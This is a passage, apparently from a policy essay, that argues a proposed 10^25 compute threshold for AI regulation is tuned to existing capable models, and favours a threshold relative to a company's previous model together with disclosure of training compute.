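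The argument for 10^25 works in reverse, from measured capability to a compute threshold. Anthropic already knows that some of its models below 10^26 are highly capable, so it proposes a threshold low enough to include them. Scaling laws play almost no part in that choice. The new threshold would also go out of date as methods improve, just as the old one did.

The scaling laws are still relevant to a training run that hasn't begun. If a company plans to use the same methods as for its last model but ten times the compute, there is good reason to expect the new model to be stronger. A threshold relative to the company's previous model, similar to the limit on jumps in compute that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, would make better use of that evidence than a fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26. It would require companies to disclose the compute they used for each model. Anthropic has so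 far disclosed only an upper limit, and only for most of one year's releases.
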